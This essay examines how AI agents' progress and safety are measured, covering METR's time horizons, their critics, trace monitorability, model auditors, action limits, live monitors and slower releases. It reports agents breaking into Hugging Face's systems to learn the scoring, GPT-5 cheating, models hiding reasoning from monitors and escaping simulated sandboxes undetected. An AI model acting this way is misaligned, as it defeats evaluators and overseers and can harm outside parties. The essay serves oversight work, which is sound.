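In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. Agents soon caught up with the larger suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When an agent passes nearly every task, the estimate depends on a few results on the longest ones, and people have often guessed those tasks' lengths instead of timing them.

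The choice of statistical method also matters more on a nearly saturated suite. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones.

A developer can compare two versions of an agent without knowing how long each task takes a person, since both versions attempt the same tasks. But the developer still needs enough hard tasks. Suppose that on 31 long tasks, the new version solves six that the old one fails, and fails two that the old one solves. The exact p-value is 0.29, so the improvement of 13 percentage points could easily be luck.

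Adding long tasks takes a lot of skilled work. If METR wrote 100 tasks of 27 hours and had three people attempt each, the attempts would take 8,100 hours, or about four years for one person. Twenty people working full time would need ten weeks. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow by more than half in those ten weeks. After a year they would be ten times as long, and timing 100 tasks of that length would take about 81,000 hours. These totals exclude the work of writing the tasks, and some attempts would fail and give no completion time.

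### What the critics dispute

METR's curve assumes that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for agents by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for agents. An agent whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as tenfold improvements.

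Outside that range the relationship was close to METR's assumption, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They warn that nobody knows whether the relationship holds for tasks longer than about 30 hours. If tasks of 30 to 100 hours were equally hard for agents, a small improvement could triple the horizon.

Their data also show that repeated trials can add little. When one agent attempted the same task several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. If each trial were independent, that share would have been about 60%.

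*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the human times, which METR's analysis treats as exact. METR counts only successful attempts, so a task that one person finished in 20 hours and two others abandoned after 30 is recorded as taking 20 hours. Allowing for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If that also applied to the 27-hour figure, the true horizon could be from 12 to 62 hours.

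The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount doesn't affect the measured rate of improvement, but an error that grows with task length would. For example, if METR found better engineers for its hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and recent progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

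Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons based on benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own employees' work. For the same models at 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap is even larger for the estimated frontier on September 1, where the benchmark-based horizon is 26.7 hours and the companies' figures work out to about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam concludes that real work is much messier than benchmark tasks.

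Part of that gap probably comes from Naam's method, which converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of many benchmarks, into time horizons. METR's longest measured horizon in November was about 27 hours at 50% success, and the same agent's horizon at 80% success must be shorter. Some of the employees' requests may also have been impossible for anyone, but a gap of more than thirtyfold for the same models is still too large to ignore.

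### Work without quick feedback

Agents may be improving fastest where improvement is easiest to measure. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in both fields, which also makes these fields well suited to training models by trial and error.

METR therefore added tasks that require judgement. In one, a model designs a new evaluation, and METR's researchers judge its quality. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the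 bar" on the evaluation-design task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Both statements can be true if a design can meet a minimum standard without being good enough for METR to use. Either way, the models had improved but couldn't yet replace the people who design evaluations. METR's Matt Putz expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

Todd (2026) objects in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress* that people confuse AI being worse at something with AI not improving at it. Todd cites LMCA, a benchmark that measures how closely models' scores for more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety match experts' scores. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match human experts in the first half of 2028. On a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed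 about 16% in November. Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

These results support Todd's claim about progress so far, but a benchmark built on experts' opinions has a limit. Suppose experts are right about 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions, and the benchmark treats their answers as correct:

| Agent | Answers that are really correct | Score on the benchmark |
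|---|---|---|
| Copies the experts, including their mistakes | 80% | 100% |
| Has better judgement, with mistakes unrelated to theirs | 95% | 77% |

A change that turned the first agent into the second would be a large improvement, but the score would fall by 23 points. The researchers' labels in TASTE have the same limit. Experts can overcome this limit by reading the agent's reasons wherever it disagrees with them and then reconsidering their own answers. This works only if they can recognise a better argument, and a persuasive agent could talk them out of correct answers. The developer can sometimes wait to see which answer proves right, but a research idea may take years to succeed or fail.

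Companies may also have informative evidence that they don't publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR states that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

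### What the trace no longer shows

Traces have often shown why a score was misleading. Researchers could see that web agents had recognised a benchmark, or that GPT-5.2 remembered a detail of Django's later code, because the models had written this down. When a model doesn't write such things down, the trace shows only its actions and its answer.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model can solve without writing out any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and an agent's work differs from a mathematics competition, but a model can now do much more of its reasoning without writing it out.

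Newer models were also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when AISI told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI does not report how often models do this without being told. A November 2026 study by OpenAI researchers, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models' ability to reason without writing their reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If this continues, traces will become less informative as models improve, even if no developer intends it.

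This complicates any comparison of traces from two versions. Suppose a scanner looks for traces where the agent mentions that it may be in a test, and finds them in 8% of the old version's traces and 3% of the new version's. The new version may suspect a test less often, or it may just write down its suspicions less often. To tell these apart, the developer can run both versions on pairs of tasks that differ only in how much they look like tests, and compare what the agents do rather than what they write.

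Long runs are also hard to check because their traces take too long to read, even when the reasoning is visible. At 250 words a minute, a person needs 67 hours to read a trace of a million words. If two versions each attempt 50 tasks and produce traces of that length, reading them all would take one person more than three years of full-time work. Reading a random 2% of each trace would take about 130 hours, but would miss any particular short event 98% of the time.

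Agents can also interfere with the measurement. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

### Letting models check the tests and the traces

The strongest argument for using models as auditors is that they can read every trace and that, as Kirgis and colleagues argue, looking for one behaviour in a trace is much easier than doing the task. OpenAI used agents to look for broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning that found many cases of cheating. That review relied on visible reasoning, so the same method may work less well on newer models.

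Auditors can also miss the same faults. Suppose one model finds 30 faults in a test suite and a second finds 24, including 18 (60%) of the first model's 30. If the two work independently, the second model's 24 faults are about 60% of the total, so the suite has about 40. Together the models found 36, which leaves about four that both missed.

Two models that learned from similar data are unlikely to find faults independently. If all 24 faults the second model found were among the 30 the first model found, the same calculation would give a total of 30 and suggest that none remained. Both models might still have missed a whole class of faults, and because they agreed, the estimate would leave those faults out.

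Using models from different developers reduces this risk. The developer can also plant known faults and count how many the auditor finds. If it finds 36 of 40, its detection rate is probably between 77% and 96%, but only for the kinds of fault the developer planted. People still need to look for other kinds, and their time is better spent on a few traces where the auditors disagree than on thousands where they agree.

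### Limiting agents to work that people can check or undo

A company doesn't need to know how reliable an agent is in general if it can check each result before relying on it. If a mistake is cheap to reverse, a rough estimate is enough. For the airline's agent, the limits might look like this:

| Action | Protection | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a seat for a day | The hold expires | Act alone |
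| Pay a standard refund | Code checks the policy and the amount first | Act alone up to a limit |
| Settle an unusual complaint | A member of staff can judge the proposal | Propose a settlement |
| Delete a customer's records | None after deletion | Ask for approval |

The case for such limits is strongest where errors are rare and serious, because testing can hardly ever rule those out. If an agent completes n independent trials without a serious error, the highest error rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n. After 100 clean trials, the rate could still be as high as 3%, and lowering that bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean trials. When each task takes 27 hours, nobody can assemble and grade that many for every new version.

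A higher average score is also a weak reason to relax the limits. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton found that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy, so a new version that solves more tasks may be no less likely to delete the wrong records.

The limits slow work down, and they become less effective as tasks grow. A reviewer may need days to check work that would have taken a person 27 hours, and undoing an early mistake can mean undoing everything the agent built on it. Splitting the work into stages that each produce a checkable result makes checking and undoing easier, but the agent then has to wait for approval, and some work, such as designing a large program, doesn't divide neatly. Actions can also look reversible when they aren't. An airline can cancel a mistaken email campaign, but it can't undo the effect on customers who have already read the messages.

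### Monitoring agents while they work

A live monitor can respond to an agent's actions as they happen, whereas a test has to predict them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) argues that monitoring can prevent harm by triggering automatic safeguards or a human review. Monitoring also covers situations that no test author imagined. The monitor is usually another model, which reads the agent's actions, its reasoning or both.

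AISI tested monitors that check only a model's actions by telling models to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what an agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the trials, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all trials. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complex actions, so stronger sandboxes and monitors work better together.

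These results also affect how a developer should read a monitor's alarms. Suppose the monitor misses 15% of the old version's harmful actions and 45% of the new version's:

| Per million actions | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 100 | 120 |
| Alarms | 85 | 66 |
| Harmful actions missed | 15 | 54 |

The new version does more harm but sets off fewer alarms, because the monitor misses over three times as much of the harm. Before treating fewer alarms as an improvement, the developer has to check the monitor on both versions, as with an LLM judge. One way is to instruct each version to attempt forbidden actions in a safe copy of the system.

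False alarms limit what staff can review. Say an agent takes 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor that catches nine of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will raise about 1,000 alarms a day. Fewer than one in a hundred will be real, and staff may start approving flagged actions without looking at them. Monitoring only the actions that are hard to undo would reduce the number of alarms and give staff more time for each.

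### Releasing new versions more slowly

Many measurements take time that more computing power can't shorten. People need weeks to attempt long tasks, experts need time to read reports, and some mistakes appear only when a customer calls back. In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* warned that progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing risk and overseeing the most advanced systems. Slower releases would give those practices a chance to catch up.

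AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations after agents in one of them acted against real people. It tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests, and by October it could resume most of the work. The pause had a purpose and a condition for ending. A delay without them only postpones the same uncertain decision, and customers keep an older version that may have worse faults.

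A company can also release a new version promptly but extend its permissions slowly. The airline might have staff review every refund at first. After 300 refunds without a serious error, which puts the error rate below about 1%, it could let the agent pay small refunds alone. After 3,000 such refunds, it could raise the limit. But those refunds are evidence only about the version that made them. An airline with 1,000 refunds a week needs three weeks to reach 3,000, so if it changes the agent every week, no version will qualify for the higher limit.
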